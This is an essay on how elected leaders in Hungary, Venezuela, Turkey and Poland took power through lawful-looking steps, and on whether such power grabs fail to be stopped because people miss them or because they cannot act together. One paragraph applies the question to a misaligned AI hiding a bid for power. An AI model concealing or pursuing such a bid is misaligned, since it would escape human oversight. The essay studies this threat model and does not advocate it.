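# Power grabs in plain sight: executive aggrandizement, self-coups, and whether detection or coordination fails

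## How leaders already in office take more power

In democratic backsliding, people in office remove the constraints that make an elected government answerable. Those constraints include the rules on who may vote and who may stand, the power of courts and legislatures to block the executive, and the freedom of journalists and investigators to find out what the government is doing. A country can lose many of these constraints and still hold elections. Political scientists call the leader in office the incumbent. Much of their recent work on how democracies fail concerns incumbents, though for most of the twentieth century they worried more about the military.

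*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) divides backsliding into six types. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, sudden seizures of extra powers by elected leaders, and crude cheating on election day. The other three had persisted or spread: coups whose leaders promise early elections, the gradual strengthening of the executive by legal means, and harassment and manipulation that tilt an election long before the vote.

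A coup in the usual sense is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to oust the sitting leader. In Chile in 1973, for example, the army under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew President Salvador Allende and imposed military rule. Coup-makers now tend to say they are rescuing democracy. Bermeo found that the share of successful coups whose leaders promised a prompt return to elections rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. But of the twelve such coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, few led quickly to competitive elections.

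Election-day fraud, such as an official stuffing a ballot box or altering a count, falsifies one result but leaves the leader and the constitution in place. Observers broadly agree that it has declined, and Bermeo quotes one as saying that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day."

In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a leader already in office uses illegal means to stay there or to take vastly more power, often by closing the legislature. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992 when he shut Congress and suspended the constitution. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops against the National Assembly. Days later, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, two of the scholars behind the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that more than half of the self-coup attempts they had recorded in democracies targeted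 the judiciary or the legislature. Around 40 percent sought to undermine an election or to keep its winner from taking office. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency like Yoon's, and about one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution.

Executive aggrandizement is slower than a self-coup and mostly legal. An elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one by one, and puts each change to some sort of vote or issues it as a lawful decree, so that he can claim a democratic mandate for it. Bermeo describes how this happened in Ecuador under Rafael Correa. In 2007 Correa asked voters whether they wanted an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent said yes. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Correa had got rid of a hostile Congress, as Fujimori did, but by holding a referendum rather than breaking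 the law. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and his government made journalists legally liable for information that was not "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized". By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, while its strongest competitor had less than 9 percent, and in December 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Correa had also cut poverty and inequality sharply, and he kept winning elections.

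Legality is therefore the main difference between the two forms, though the line is not always clear. When Evo Morales of Bolivia got around his term limit in 2017 with court approval, Chin and Wright left this off their list because the procedure was constitutional, whatever its effect on democracy. A leader can also try both methods. In February 2020, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador brought armed soldiers into the legislative assembly and threatened to dissolve it, then backed down. Chin and Wright, in Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* (2025), class this as a failed self-coup. Bukele faced no legal or political consequences. His party won a supermajority the next year and has since lifted presidential term limits by vote.

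### Checks from voters and checks from institutions

In either case, the incumbent takes away someone's ability to say no. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides the people who can say no into two groups. Vertical constraints come from the electorate or other large groups of citizens, who can vote a leader out or protest in the streets. Horizontal constraints come from other members of the elite, such as judges who strike down a decree, legislators who refuse to pass a bill, party leaders who withdraw their support, and editors who publish what the government wants kept quiet.

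Voters and oversight bodies depend on each other. Oversight bodies are the courts, newspapers, prosecutors and commissions that investigate the leader and warn the public. Voters can punish only what they hear about, and they hear about most of it from these bodies. Judges and editors are few and easy to replace unless many citizens would object. An incumbent who wants to escape both voters and oversight bodies does not need to attack them at the same time. In Ecuador, the election rules changed after Congress was already gone.

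Grillo and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of gain for an incumbent. He may win more freedom to choose policy while in office, for example by removing judicial review by decree, or a better chance of keeping office after voters have turned against him, for example by redrawing the electoral map. They use "aggrandizement" only for the gain in freedom and call the other "electoral manipulation". Bermeo's more common usage of "aggrandizement" covers legal changes of both kinds.

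### How common each form is

Scholars can count self-coups because each has a date and an illegal act, but they disagree on the number. A tally reported in the press in January 2021 listed 148 attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight earlier datasets with his own coding and counted 147 events between 1950 and 2022. The similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because Goldsmith set aside another 90 incidents that met only some of his criteria, and he notes that researchers disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. Counting only democratically elected leaders, Chin and Wright found 46 attempts from 1945 to December 2024.

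Most scholars of coups leave out self-coups. In *A Coup at the Capitol?*, Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) collected definitions of coups going back to 1639 and point out that modern ones require a move against the leader currently in power. The earliest definition on their list, by the French writer Gabriel Naudé, instead described bold acts by princes, outside the common law, to preserve the state.

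Ordinary coups are much more common than self-coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. Only about half of ordinary attempts succeed, whereas Chin and Wright estimate that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders do. This difference does not show that self-coups are nearly impossible to stop, because a president who expects his generals and his party to refuse will usually not try, and datasets don't include attempts that were never made.

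Whether self-coups are becoming more frequent depends on the years and the definition. Bermeo counted five in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, and concluded that they had declined. Chin and Wright find that a third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the decade before December 2024. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bermeo's period ends just before that decade begins and she counts only leaders who suspend the constitution outright, which happened in about a fifth of Chin and Wright's cases. Still, the decline she reported does not seem to have lasted.

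Aggrandizement is harder to count because it has no single date and often no clear first act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the elected leaders of "several dozen democracies" have taken their countries in an illiberal or autocratic direction over the past twenty years, though its examples include Tunisia and South Korea, where the leaders attempted self-coups. The dataset article *Incumbent takeovers* reports 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. That is an average of nearly two per leader, which fits the idea that leaders take power in stages. However, the dataset covers every kind of regime, so it includes dictators who added to the power they already had.

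The most widely used measure of gradual democratic decline comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores nearly every country each year on many aspects of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It found that nearly a quarter of all countries were autocratizing, its term for moving away from democracy, and that a record 41 percent of the world's population lived in them. Six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

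The quarter of the world's countries that V-Dem classes as autocratizing can include autocracies becoming harsher, so it is not a count of elected leaders removing checks. Population figures also depend heavily on a few large countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop, which is much smaller if India is still counted as a democracy. Our World in Data relies on a classification built from V-Dem's data, so it does not independently confirm V-Dem's findings.

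Some political scientists doubt that backsliding is rising worldwide. Grillo and colleagues, citing Andrew Little and Anne Meng, call it an open question whether backsliding now outpaces democratization. Little and Meng point out that indices like V-Dem rest largely on the ratings of country experts, while facts that anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show much less decline. Some of the fall in the ratings may therefore come from experts becoming more pessimistic. This dispute is about the global average, and it casts little doubt on the cases in which the laws, decrees and dismissals are on the record.

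### What has to happen for someone to stop it

Suppose a president signs an order that lets her dismiss any judge on the court that settles disputed elections. The order will stand unless five conditions are all met.

Detection means learning that an act has taken place. When a government does not publish what it does, detection depends on oversight bodies. If the government keeps an order to remove judges secret until the day they lose their posts, detection has failed, even if citizens would have risen up against the order had they known.

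Interpretation means judging whether a known act is a power grab or ordinary politics. This is difficult because honest governments reform courts too. Suppose the president publishes the order and says that cases have piled up because judges are idle. The public believes her, though it would never knowingly put up with an attack on the court.

Willingness means caring enough about the power grab to make a sacrifice to stop it. People might lose a job, spend a night in jail, or just have to vote for a party whose taxes they dislike. In this version, everyone understands what the order is for, but a majority would rather have the pensions the president offers than an impartial court.

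Coordination means enough people acting together when each will act only if the others do. Private anger is not enough, because people cannot see how angry others are. Even if nine in ten citizens want a leader's order withdrawn and would join a large general strike, the strike will fail if each expects to be nearly alone.

Capacity is the ability to prevail once people act together. It depends on what they can withhold from the government and which side the soldiers and police take. Here the whole country strikes, but the president, who has oil revenue and a loyal police force, waits three weeks and then dismisses the judges.

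The five cases look alike from abroad because in each one a president signed an order and nobody stopped her, but the remedies have little in common. A newspaper investigation would have changed the outcome in the republic where the order was kept secret in a safe, but not in the one where voters cared more about their pensions than about the order.

Formal models of backsliding tend to isolate one or two of these steps. In the general framework that Grillo and colleagues use to compare such models, the incumbent proposes a move against democracy, and a single Restrainer, such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to oppose it. She loses *c* by opposing, and her opposition defeats the move with probability *q*, so she opposes only when *q* multiplied by the harm she would avert is greater than *c*. Suppose her chance of success is one in five, she values averting the harm at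 10, and she would lose 3 by opposing. Her expected benefit is 2, which is less than 3, so she keeps quiet even though she recognizes the move and objects to it. A Restrainer with little power to stop a move can therefore look indifferent to it. Detection and interpretation cannot fail in this framework because the Restrainer sees the move for what it is, and coordination cannot fail because there is only one Restrainer. Particular models relax some of these assumptions.

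In Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, elected leaders dismantled the checks on their power through public and mostly legal steps, and nobody stopped them at the time. The question is which of the five things was missing. The answer also bears on the claim that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, differs from human power-seekers because it would hide its bid for power. If people usually defeat the power grabs they can see, an AI's ability to hide would remove their main protection. If they often see a power grab and still fail to stop it, catching the AI in the act would protect them less than the claim suggests.

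## What the public could see in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey

Leaders in all three countries took most of their steps in public, holding votes, publishing the laws and giving reasons for them. Detection therefore seldom failed in the early years, when opponents could still use courts, newspapers and seats in parliament. But warnings came sooner in some countries than in others. Hungary's government had critics in print within days, while many Turks who cared about democracy campaigned for the referendum that gave Recep Tayyip Erdoğan control over the courts.

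### Hungary, 2010 to 2014

In April 2010 Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two thirds of its members could amend the constitution in a single vote. Scheppele (2018) points out in *Autocratic Legalism* that Orbán could now change any law at will, including the constitution. The government's programme, published by the National Assembly of Hungary (2010), openly described the election as a revolution in the polling booths and promised a new social contract. Voters had a chance to object in the local elections that October, but Fidesz won 58 percent and elected mayors in 22 of the 23 largest cities, according to *In a state of necessity*, a study from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW).

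By then the rewriting of the constitution had begun. Kovács and Tóth, in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, count ten changes to it in half a year. One of them, in November 2010, took away most of the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws. The government presented such limits as part of controlling public debt. The judges could still strike down a tax on a few grounds, such as the right to human dignity, and in May 2011 they struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on that ground.

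Parliament passed the media legislation in pieces between June and December 2010. According to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, the original wording imposed large fines on broadcasters, publishers and websites whose content the authorities considered offensive, unbalanced or against the public interest. Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner responsible for media, wrote to Budapest about it on 23 December. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2011) reported soon afterwards that she was confident Hungary would make any changes that European law required. On 19 January, nine months after the election, members of the European Parliament criticized Orbán in a debate on the law. Greens/EFA's *Hungarian media law* (2011), a press release from the Green group, already called the law part of "wider democratic restrictions".

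Kroes settled with Hungary in mid-February, after its government agreed to reword a few provisions. OSW's *The Hungarian government consults amendments to the media law* (2011) reports that she left out the independence of the new media board, which critics cared about most, because EU law contained no criteria for judging it. The timing also helped Orbán. The political groups in the European Parliament dropped a planned vote because Hungary had accepted the Commission's requests the night before, according to Agence Europe's *Media law in Hungary vote for a resolution in Thursday's plenary*.

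Three weeks later, on 10 March 2011, the European Parliament passed its *Resolution on media law in Hungary* (2011) by 316 votes to 264, with 33 abstentions. Members objected that the media authorities were politically homogeneous and that the law left key terms undefined, so journalists could not know when they were breaking it. They also deplored the Commission's decision to pursue only three points. Agence Europe's *Media law, Budapest attacks "witch hunt"* (2011) reported that a Hungarian minister called the resolution a continuing "witch hunt".

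Four days after that vote, legislators from the governing parties introduced a new constitution. Parliament adopted it five weeks later, on 18 April, by 262 votes to 44. The Budapest magazine D&T (2011) reported the same day that the Socialists and a green party had boycotted both the drafting and the vote, because they saw the new constitution as an attempt to entrench the government. The government said the new text would complete the transition from communism, put the economy on a sound footing and prevent scandals like those that had tainted the previous government. The argument about communism had some force, because Hungary was still using a heavily amended constitution from 1949. In Ablonczy's *Conversations on the Fundamental Law of Hungary*, a speaker for the governing side argues that earlier governments had wanted to replace it and failed.

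The most authoritative criticism came in the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011). The commission is a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It had already objected in March, while the bill was before parliament, to the tight deadlines and the lack of debate. In June it was mainly worried about the "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or change only with two thirds of the members present. The new constitution mentioned them more than 50 times and required them for subjects such as family policy, taxation and pensions, which most democracies settle by simple majority. If Fidesz fixed the pension rules in a cardinal law and then lost power to a coalition with 55 percent of the seats, the coalition would be unable to change them. The commission warned that "the principle of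 democracy itself is at risk" if parliament writes detailed rules into such laws.

Yet in the same opinion the commission called the adoption of the constitution "a commendable step". It noted that Austria, Croatia and France also use laws of this kind, and it had heard on a visit in May that the majority and the opposition would cooperate on the implementing legislation. The Council of Europe's press notice, *Venice Commission Hungary* (2011), began with the praise. People in Hungary had trouble learning about the rest. In HCLU's *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission's opinion*, three Hungarian rights groups complained that there was no official translation and that governing-party politicians were making misleading statements about the opinion. In August 2011 they wrote in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice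 Commission* (2011) that there had been no meaningful debate on the opinion in the country.

Changes to the courts were equally public but harder to understand. Parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, which helped Fidesz gain control of it, although by Scheppele's reckoning this still took three years. Parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges, which emptied nearly half of the lower-court presidencies because Hungarian judges reach the top by long service. In 2012 the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice both ruled against the lower retirement age, the European court on grounds of age discrimination, but by then other people held many of the posts.

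At the end of 2011 Hungary's parliament passed a new electoral law that redrew the districts and nearly halved the number of seats, which the government could present as a saving. In the 2014 election the government's share of the vote fell to about 45 percent, and it kept two thirds of the seats, though Orbán said that summer that it had done so by just one seat. Some voters had evidently turned away, but under the new rules this did him very little harm.

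Foreign and Hungarian scholars had described the pattern well before that election. After two years of Fidesz rule, *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti and colleagues) reported that the government faced few checks on its power and was placing loyalists in long-term posts, where they could veto later governments' decisions. In March 2013 the Carnegie Endowment published a warning that Orbán seemed intent on revenge "even at the price of undermining democracy". The European Parliament did not invoke Article 7, the EU procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights, until September 2018.

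Many informed people read the same texts in 2011 and declined to raise an alarm. The 264 members who voted against the media resolution knew what the law said. Diritti Comparati's *The new Hungarian Constitution and Europe* records that 274 members, who also knew, opposed a second resolution on 5 July 2011 asking Hungary to follow the Venice Commission's advice. The European People's Party, the centre-right group to which Fidesz belonged, had opposed the media resolution, so party loyalty must explain part of the opposition, but the vote totals don't show how many members acted from loyalty and how many had honest doubts.

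### Venezuela, 1999 to 2013

Hugo Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 after campaigning openly for a new constitution, which he said would end a corrupt two-party order. In April 1999 voters agreed to elect an assembly to write one. Chávez designed the electoral rules, and Scheppele reports that his side took 95 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the vote. The new constitution had many democratic innovations, but Corrales (2015) points out in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* that it also abolished the Senate, banned public funding for parties and let the president dissolve the legislature under certain conditions. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election. About 72 percent of voters approved it in December 1999, though more than half of the electorate did not vote.

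Some observers saw the danger at once. In August 1999 Cecilia Sosa, the president of Venezuela's Supreme Court, resigned after her colleagues accepted the assembly's power over the judiciary, and said that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom worldwide, lowered Venezuela from Free to Partly Free in its 1999–2000 report. Others preferred to wait. The American ambassador in Caracas, John Maisto, advised people to judge Chávez by what he did rather than what he said. That was reasonable advice about a president who talked a great deal, but it meant giving little weight to his statements, which were unusually frank about his aims.

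In May 2004 Chávez's majority passed a law that enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, and it then filled the new seats. Human Rights Watch warned within weeks that the law threatened the court's independence. Chávez's supporters replied that the old court was itself partisan, because it had refused to try officers who took part in a failed coup against him in 2002. Voters kept him in office in a recall referendum that August, with 59 percent, but they were judging his whole record, not the court law. Corrales cites a study that found no rulings against the government among the 45,474 the Supreme Court issued from 2005 onwards.

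Venezuelan voters rejected an end to presidential term limits the first time they were asked. In December 2007 Chávez held a referendum on a package of constitutional changes that included it, and lost by about 51 percent to 49. He accepted the result. Fourteen months later he held a narrower referendum on ending term limits for governors, mayors and legislators as well as the president, and about 55 percent voted yes. Voters could not have missed this step, since they considered it twice, and the second time a majority wanted it or did not mind it enough to vote no.

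Other measures gradually moved power to the president. Corrales lists four laws, from 1999, 2000, 2007 and 2010, that let Chávez rule by decree. A telecommunications law of 2000 let the government suspend a private broadcaster's licence if this was "convenient for the interests of the nation". In 2007 the government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular television channel, saying the channel had supported the 2002 coup. Large numbers of students marched against the decision, but the channel still went off the air.

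Scholars still find it difficult to say when Venezuela stopped being a democracy. In *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999-2021*, Corrales describes the country as semi-authoritarian during the 2000s and fully authoritarian from 2015. In *Por que Maduro ainda não caiu* (2020), the Portuguese version of an article about Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, he writes that the erosion began ambiguously. He wrote that with hindsight, so people in 1999 had at least as much reason to be unsure.

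### Turkey, 2010 to 2017

Of the three countries, Turkey is where the danger was least obvious. Its 1982 constitution was written under military rule, and the courts and the army had a record of overriding elected politicians. Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party had governed since 2002. In September 2010, on the thirtieth anniversary of the last full military coup, it held a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, which voters had to accept or reject as a whole. The government said the changes would bring Turkey closer to European standards. One change lifted the legal immunity of the generals behind the 1980 coup. Another, according to Bermeo, gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court.

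The main opposition party said that the government wanted to control the judiciary. A group of liberal intellectuals who had read the changes disagreed. They judged that a court the elected president chose would be more democratic than one that guarded a military constitution, and campaigned under the slogan "Not enough, but yes". About 58 percent of voters approved the changes, and the EU's enlargement commissioner called the result a step in the right direction. Bermeo notes that even critics credit Turkey's reforms with "a democratizing edge", since many of the reforms weakened officials whose commitment to democracy was poor.

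By 2014 the Turkish government's intentions were harder to see as innocent. A corruption investigation had reached the families of several ministers, and the government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, a former ally, who it said had infiltrated the police and courts. It passed a law that let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs judges and control the board that disciplines them. The Constitutional Court struck down much of the law that April, but its rulings are not retroactive, so the appointments the minister had already made stood. According to Bermeo, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts within six months of the law.

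On 15 July 2016 a faction of the army tried to overthrow Erdoğan, and around 250 people died. The government declared a state of emergency five days later and kept renewing it for two years. It used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and close newspapers, broadcasters and associations. The decrees appeared in the official gazette with long lists of names, so anyone could look up who had been dismissed. The official reason for the purge was partly true, because there had been a coup attempt and the main opposition parties had condemned it.

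While the emergency was still in force, the government called a referendum on abolishing the office of prime minister and giving all executive power to the president. The president could issue wide-ranging decrees with the force of law and would have more control over the choice of judges. Scheppele calculates that Erdoğan could stay in office under the new rules until 2029, and perhaps 2034. Constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe warned in March 2017, a month before the vote, that the plan was a dangerous step backwards. It passed by only 51 percent to 49, although the government campaigned with emergency powers and most television stations on its side. That makes it hard to believe that the public at large had failed to notice what was at stake.

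### How lawful form supplies the excuse

When critics accused Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan of taking too much power, each could reply that he had won an election, followed the procedure and passed a law. Corrales coined the term "autocratic legalism" for Chávez's version of this, and the legal scholar Fabio de Sa e Silva credits Scheppele with developing the idea and popularizing it among law and society scholars.

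Corrales defines autocratic legalism as the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive. Use means passing laws, through the proper procedures, that shift power to the executive. Abuse means enforcing laws selectively, for example by fining hostile newspapers and forgiving the fines if their editorial line changes. Non-use means ignoring the law, as when Venezuela's electoral council let the governing party exceed the limits on campaign spending and airtime. Scheppele's narrower definition covers leaders who combine an electoral mandate with constitutional and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda. Both definitions cover the early steps, but Corrales's also includes plain illegality, which became more important in Venezuela as the government became less popular.

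The excuse works partly because a single law can combine different provisions. Corrales finds that the autocratic part of a Venezuelan law often sat among clauses that gave citizens' groups new rights or money, so these groups had a reason to support the whole law. Anyone who attacked the law seemed to be attacking the groups too. He adds that the opposition could not easily challenge these laws in court, because parliament had approved them by constitutional procedures.

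The leaders also defended their changes by pointing to other democracies. Hungary and later Poland claimed to have borrowed their judicial reforms from other EU members. Scheppele answers that democracies vary widely in how they choose judges or draw districts, and that arrangements which may be harmless where they come from are toxic in some combinations. A critic who examines one rule at a time will therefore tend to find nothing wrong, or nothing that some respectable country doesn't also do. This happened to the Commission with Hungary's media law. Its officials compared particular provisions with EU law, but they had no provision to compare with the makeup of the board.

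Even experts could be unsure about a single change. Scheppele's best example is the enlargement of the constitutional courts, which Erdoğan carried out first and Orbán copied a year later. Both leaders added judges and at the same time allowed individuals to bring complaints to the court. Those complaints could greatly increase the caseload, which would justify more judges, so critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. The number of new judges was public, but to settle the question critics also needed to know who chose them and how they would rule over the following years.

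Scheppele also blames the way people learn history. Most people picture dictatorship as it was under Hitler and Stalin, with emergency decrees, mass arrests and tanks, and they relax when these are missing. She argues that the new autocrats know this and avoid those scenes. They leave a few small opposition newspapers and weak parties in place, and their critics may lose their jobs but stay out of jail. Her argument fits Hungary well, but it fits Turkey after July 2016 much less well, because Erdoğan did declare an emergency and jail opponents, and no one stopped him despite these familiar danger signs.

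Her explanation also does not fully fit the Hungarian record. Within two months of the constitution's adoption, the Venice Commission explained clearly how the cardinal laws would constrain later governments, so the laws' lawful form did not stop experts from understanding that danger. It did give a respectable excuse to politicians who had other reasons for leaving Orbán alone, such as party ties or a wish to avoid a quarrel during Hungary's EU presidency.

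### What stayed out of sight

The public record is thinnest on what leaders and their allies did privately to owners, editors and judges. In 1998 all 89 of Venezuela's newspapers were private and independent, and by 2014 Corrales could classify only 56 percent of 102 papers that way. The share of independent television channels fell from 88 percent to 46 percent. People could see a channel change hands or a newspaper shrink, but they could not so easily see officials pressing editors to run particular stories. At least 37 papers had to cut their print runs for lack of newsprint, and readers could not easily tell whether the cause was the failing economy or the government's refusal to give a paper the foreign currency to buy more.

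Scheppele describes the same method in Hungary and elsewhere, where governments withdraw advertising from a critical newspaper and a friendly businessman buys it, or an inspector finds a small violation and evicts an organization from its offices. She says people might easily mistake these measures for bad luck in the market. In Turkey, holding companies that depended on government contracts owned many news outlets. More than 80 journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013, according to Bermeo. The public could see the dismissals, but only the people involved knew whether a minister had telephoned the owner or the owner had acted on a guess about what the minister wanted.

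Turkey passed a law that let the national intelligence organization collect any information from any entity in the country without asking a judge. Citizens could read the law, but they could not find out whether the agency had used it on them, and no judge could review its use.

Outsiders also found it hard to check the vote counts. In Venezuela the opposition alleged fraud as early as the recall referendum of August 2004, which Chávez won by a wide margin. In April 2013 Maduro won the presidential election by only 235,000 votes, and the opposition asked for a new vote at roughly 5,700 polling tables. The electoral council refused a full audit, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Corrales reports the opposition's allegations, including possible fraud at a few polling centres, but does not claim that Maduro lost. He counts more than 45 types of irregularity across sixteen elections,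 and many of these, such as polling centres staying open past their hours, were visible to the public. In Turkey's 2017 referendum the electoral board decided during the count to accept ballots without the official stamp. Opposition parties said there were enough of these ballots to change the result, but they had no independent court in which to prove it.

As governments gained control of the media and courts, acts that would once have been easy to see became harder to find out about. When Venezuela's opposition held a large march in Caracas in January 2015, no television channel broadcast it, and one channel gave the opposition's statements five minutes that evening. Venezuelans could read dozens of independent papers in 1999, but by 2015 someone in Caracas might not hear about a march across the city. The claim that these power grabs happened in plain sight is therefore much truer of the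 first steps than of the later ones. But people were better able to stop the leaders at the start, so any later failure to detect cannot explain why they did not act in the early years.

### Acts and aims

The leaders' aims were harder to see than their actions, though not completely hidden. In autumn 2009 Orbán gave a talk to sympathetic intellectuals in the village of Kötcse. According to Magyar Nemzet's *PM Orban To Set Direction In Kotcse* (2025), he described a "central power field" that might shape Hungarian politics for the next 15 to 20 years. He meant that one large party would govern for a long time, instead of two parties alternating in power. A weekly printed the text in February 2010, two months before the election. But he did not say in the talk that he would remove judges or rewrite the electoral law, and he did not campaign on a new constitution. A voter who read the talk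 could reasonably have concluded that Orbán hoped to win several elections in a row, as most party leaders do.

Orbán became more explicit after he won again. In the summer of 2014 he publicly announced that he was building an "illiberal" state. *Viktor Orbán's speech at Kötcse* (BudaPost, 2014) reports that in September he told the same gathering that the plan had worked and that Fidesz must now inflict a final defeat on the left. In *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's speech at the 28th congress of Fidesz* (2019), he summarized his programme as "Democracy yes, liberalism no." Historians can now connect the 2009 talk to the 2019 speech, but voters in 2010 had only the 2009 talk.

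In some cases there may have been no settled plan to discover. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, argue that a president who sidesteps the courts or the legislature may be acting from weakness, because he distrusts his opponents' commitment to democracy, and may not at first intend to end democracy himself. They say the opposition faces severe uncertainty. If a president uses a decree to get around the legislature on one issue, opponents who treat it as a single incident will regret not taking a stand if it proves to be the beginning of an attack. But if they resist and it was only a single incident, they waste resources and may provoke him into going further. Scheppele, who is more inclined than they are to think such leaders follow a plan, accepts that Erdoğan had been in office for years before it was clear that he planned to change the structure of the government.

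The early signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Rafael Correa of Ecuador took many of the same steps, yet he allowed an election in 2017 and left the presidency. In Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, anyone who followed the news could know that the leader had rewritten the constitution and changed who chose the judges. They could also know that lawyers, opposition parties or foreign bodies considered this dangerous, in Hungary within weeks and in Venezuela within a year. In Turkey in 2010, the opposition told voters the changes were dangerous, but the EU disagreed. People had to infer from the leaders' actions whether Chávez, Orbán or Erdoğan would one day refuse to be voted out, and in the early years careful people reached different conclusions.

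## Seeing an act and knowing what it means

Voters in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey could read the new laws but had to guess what the leader would do with them. The best argument that information failed in these countries is that most voters would have removed a leader if they had known he meant to make himself impossible to remove. On this account, they kept him because an ordinary reformer would have done the same things he had done so far. If this is right, voters cared enough about democracy to defend it but did not realize it was under attack.

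### The same reform from two kinds of leader

Political scientists have worked this argument out most fully for Poland. In October 2015 the Law and Justice party won a majority of seats with a minority of the vote, and it soon began replacing judges on the Constitutional Tribunal. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa 2020) explains why many Poles believed the party's reasons for replacing them. Several post-communist countries had exposed or dismissed officials who had worked with the old secret police. Poland's parliament passed laws to do the same, but the tribunal struck them down, partly on the grounds that communist law had required judges to collaborate and that a new democracy should not punish people retroactively. As a result, judges were barely vetted.

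Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's Law and Justice party, could present the removal of judges as completing a break with communism that earlier governments had left unfinished. In 2018 protesters shouting "Constitution!" interrupted a speech at the Gdańsk shipyard by President Andrzej Duda, the party's ally. He replied that most people on the coast felt threatened because the Supreme Court still had judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law. A party would have replaced judges whether it sincerely wanted to finish the break with communism or wanted obedient courts.

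*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this situation. Grillo and colleagues summarize an earlier, 2021 version in which the incumbent is either an ideologue or a closet autocrat, and only he knows which. Both want to move policy a long way. The ideologue wants to reform the country's institutions only to pass his policies, while the closet autocrat also wants the extra power for its own sake. Voters see his proposed reform, then either keep him or replace him with a challenger who will leave policy as it is.

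A small example shows why voters who hate autocracy might keep an autocrat. The existing policy is at 0, the incumbent's favourite is at 1, and voters want 0.3. Their loss from a policy is the square of its distance from what they want, so they lose 0.09 under a challenger who leaves policy at 0. The incumbent proposes a reform of size 0.4, which lets him move policy to 0.4. If he is an ideologue, the policy overshoots by 0.1 and voters lose only 0.01, so they should keep him. If he is a closet autocrat, he will also use his new powers against them, which adds the square of the reform's size, 0.16, to their loss. The total of 0.17 is nearly twice their loss under the challenger.

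Voters don't know which kind of leader they have, so they multiply the 0.16 by the chance that he is an autocrat. Keeping him is better for them as long as they put that chance below one half. Voters who put it at one in five will re-elect him, and they are right to, given what they know. With these payoffs, they will accept any reform up to 2*w*/(1+*a*), where *w* is the policy change they want and *a* is the chance that the incumbent is a closet autocrat. In the example, that limit is 0.5.

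The incumbent can work out the limit too. In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern in which nobody gains by changing course alone, the ideologue and the autocrat both propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters learn nothing from the proposal. They find out which leader they have only after they have re-elected him and he has the new powers. Milan Svolik, another political scientist, explains such re-elections differently. In his model, voters recognize the autocrat and prefer him to an opponent whose policies they dislike.

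This also means that voters who want more policy change will take bigger risks, even if they value democracy as much as everyone else. If voters in the example wanted a change of 0.5 instead of 0.3, they would accept reforms up to 0.83. Grillo and colleagues note that voters can sometimes separate the two kinds of leader by refusing all but modest reforms, but then an honest reformer can't give them the policy they want. A Pole who sincerely wanted communist-era judges removed could protect the courts from Kaczyński only by giving up that goal.

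Chiopris and colleagues tested the model with a survey experiment in Poland and report clear support for it. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, report a more specific result from an experiment around the 2019 national elections. When people were uncertain about an incumbent's true intentions, those with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to re-elect him after sweeping changes. This supports the idea that uncertainty helps incumbents, but it also suggests that the effect depends on how strongly people are attached to democracy. In the model, backsliding can occur without any weakness in that attachment, but the Polish evidence does not show that this has happened in practice.

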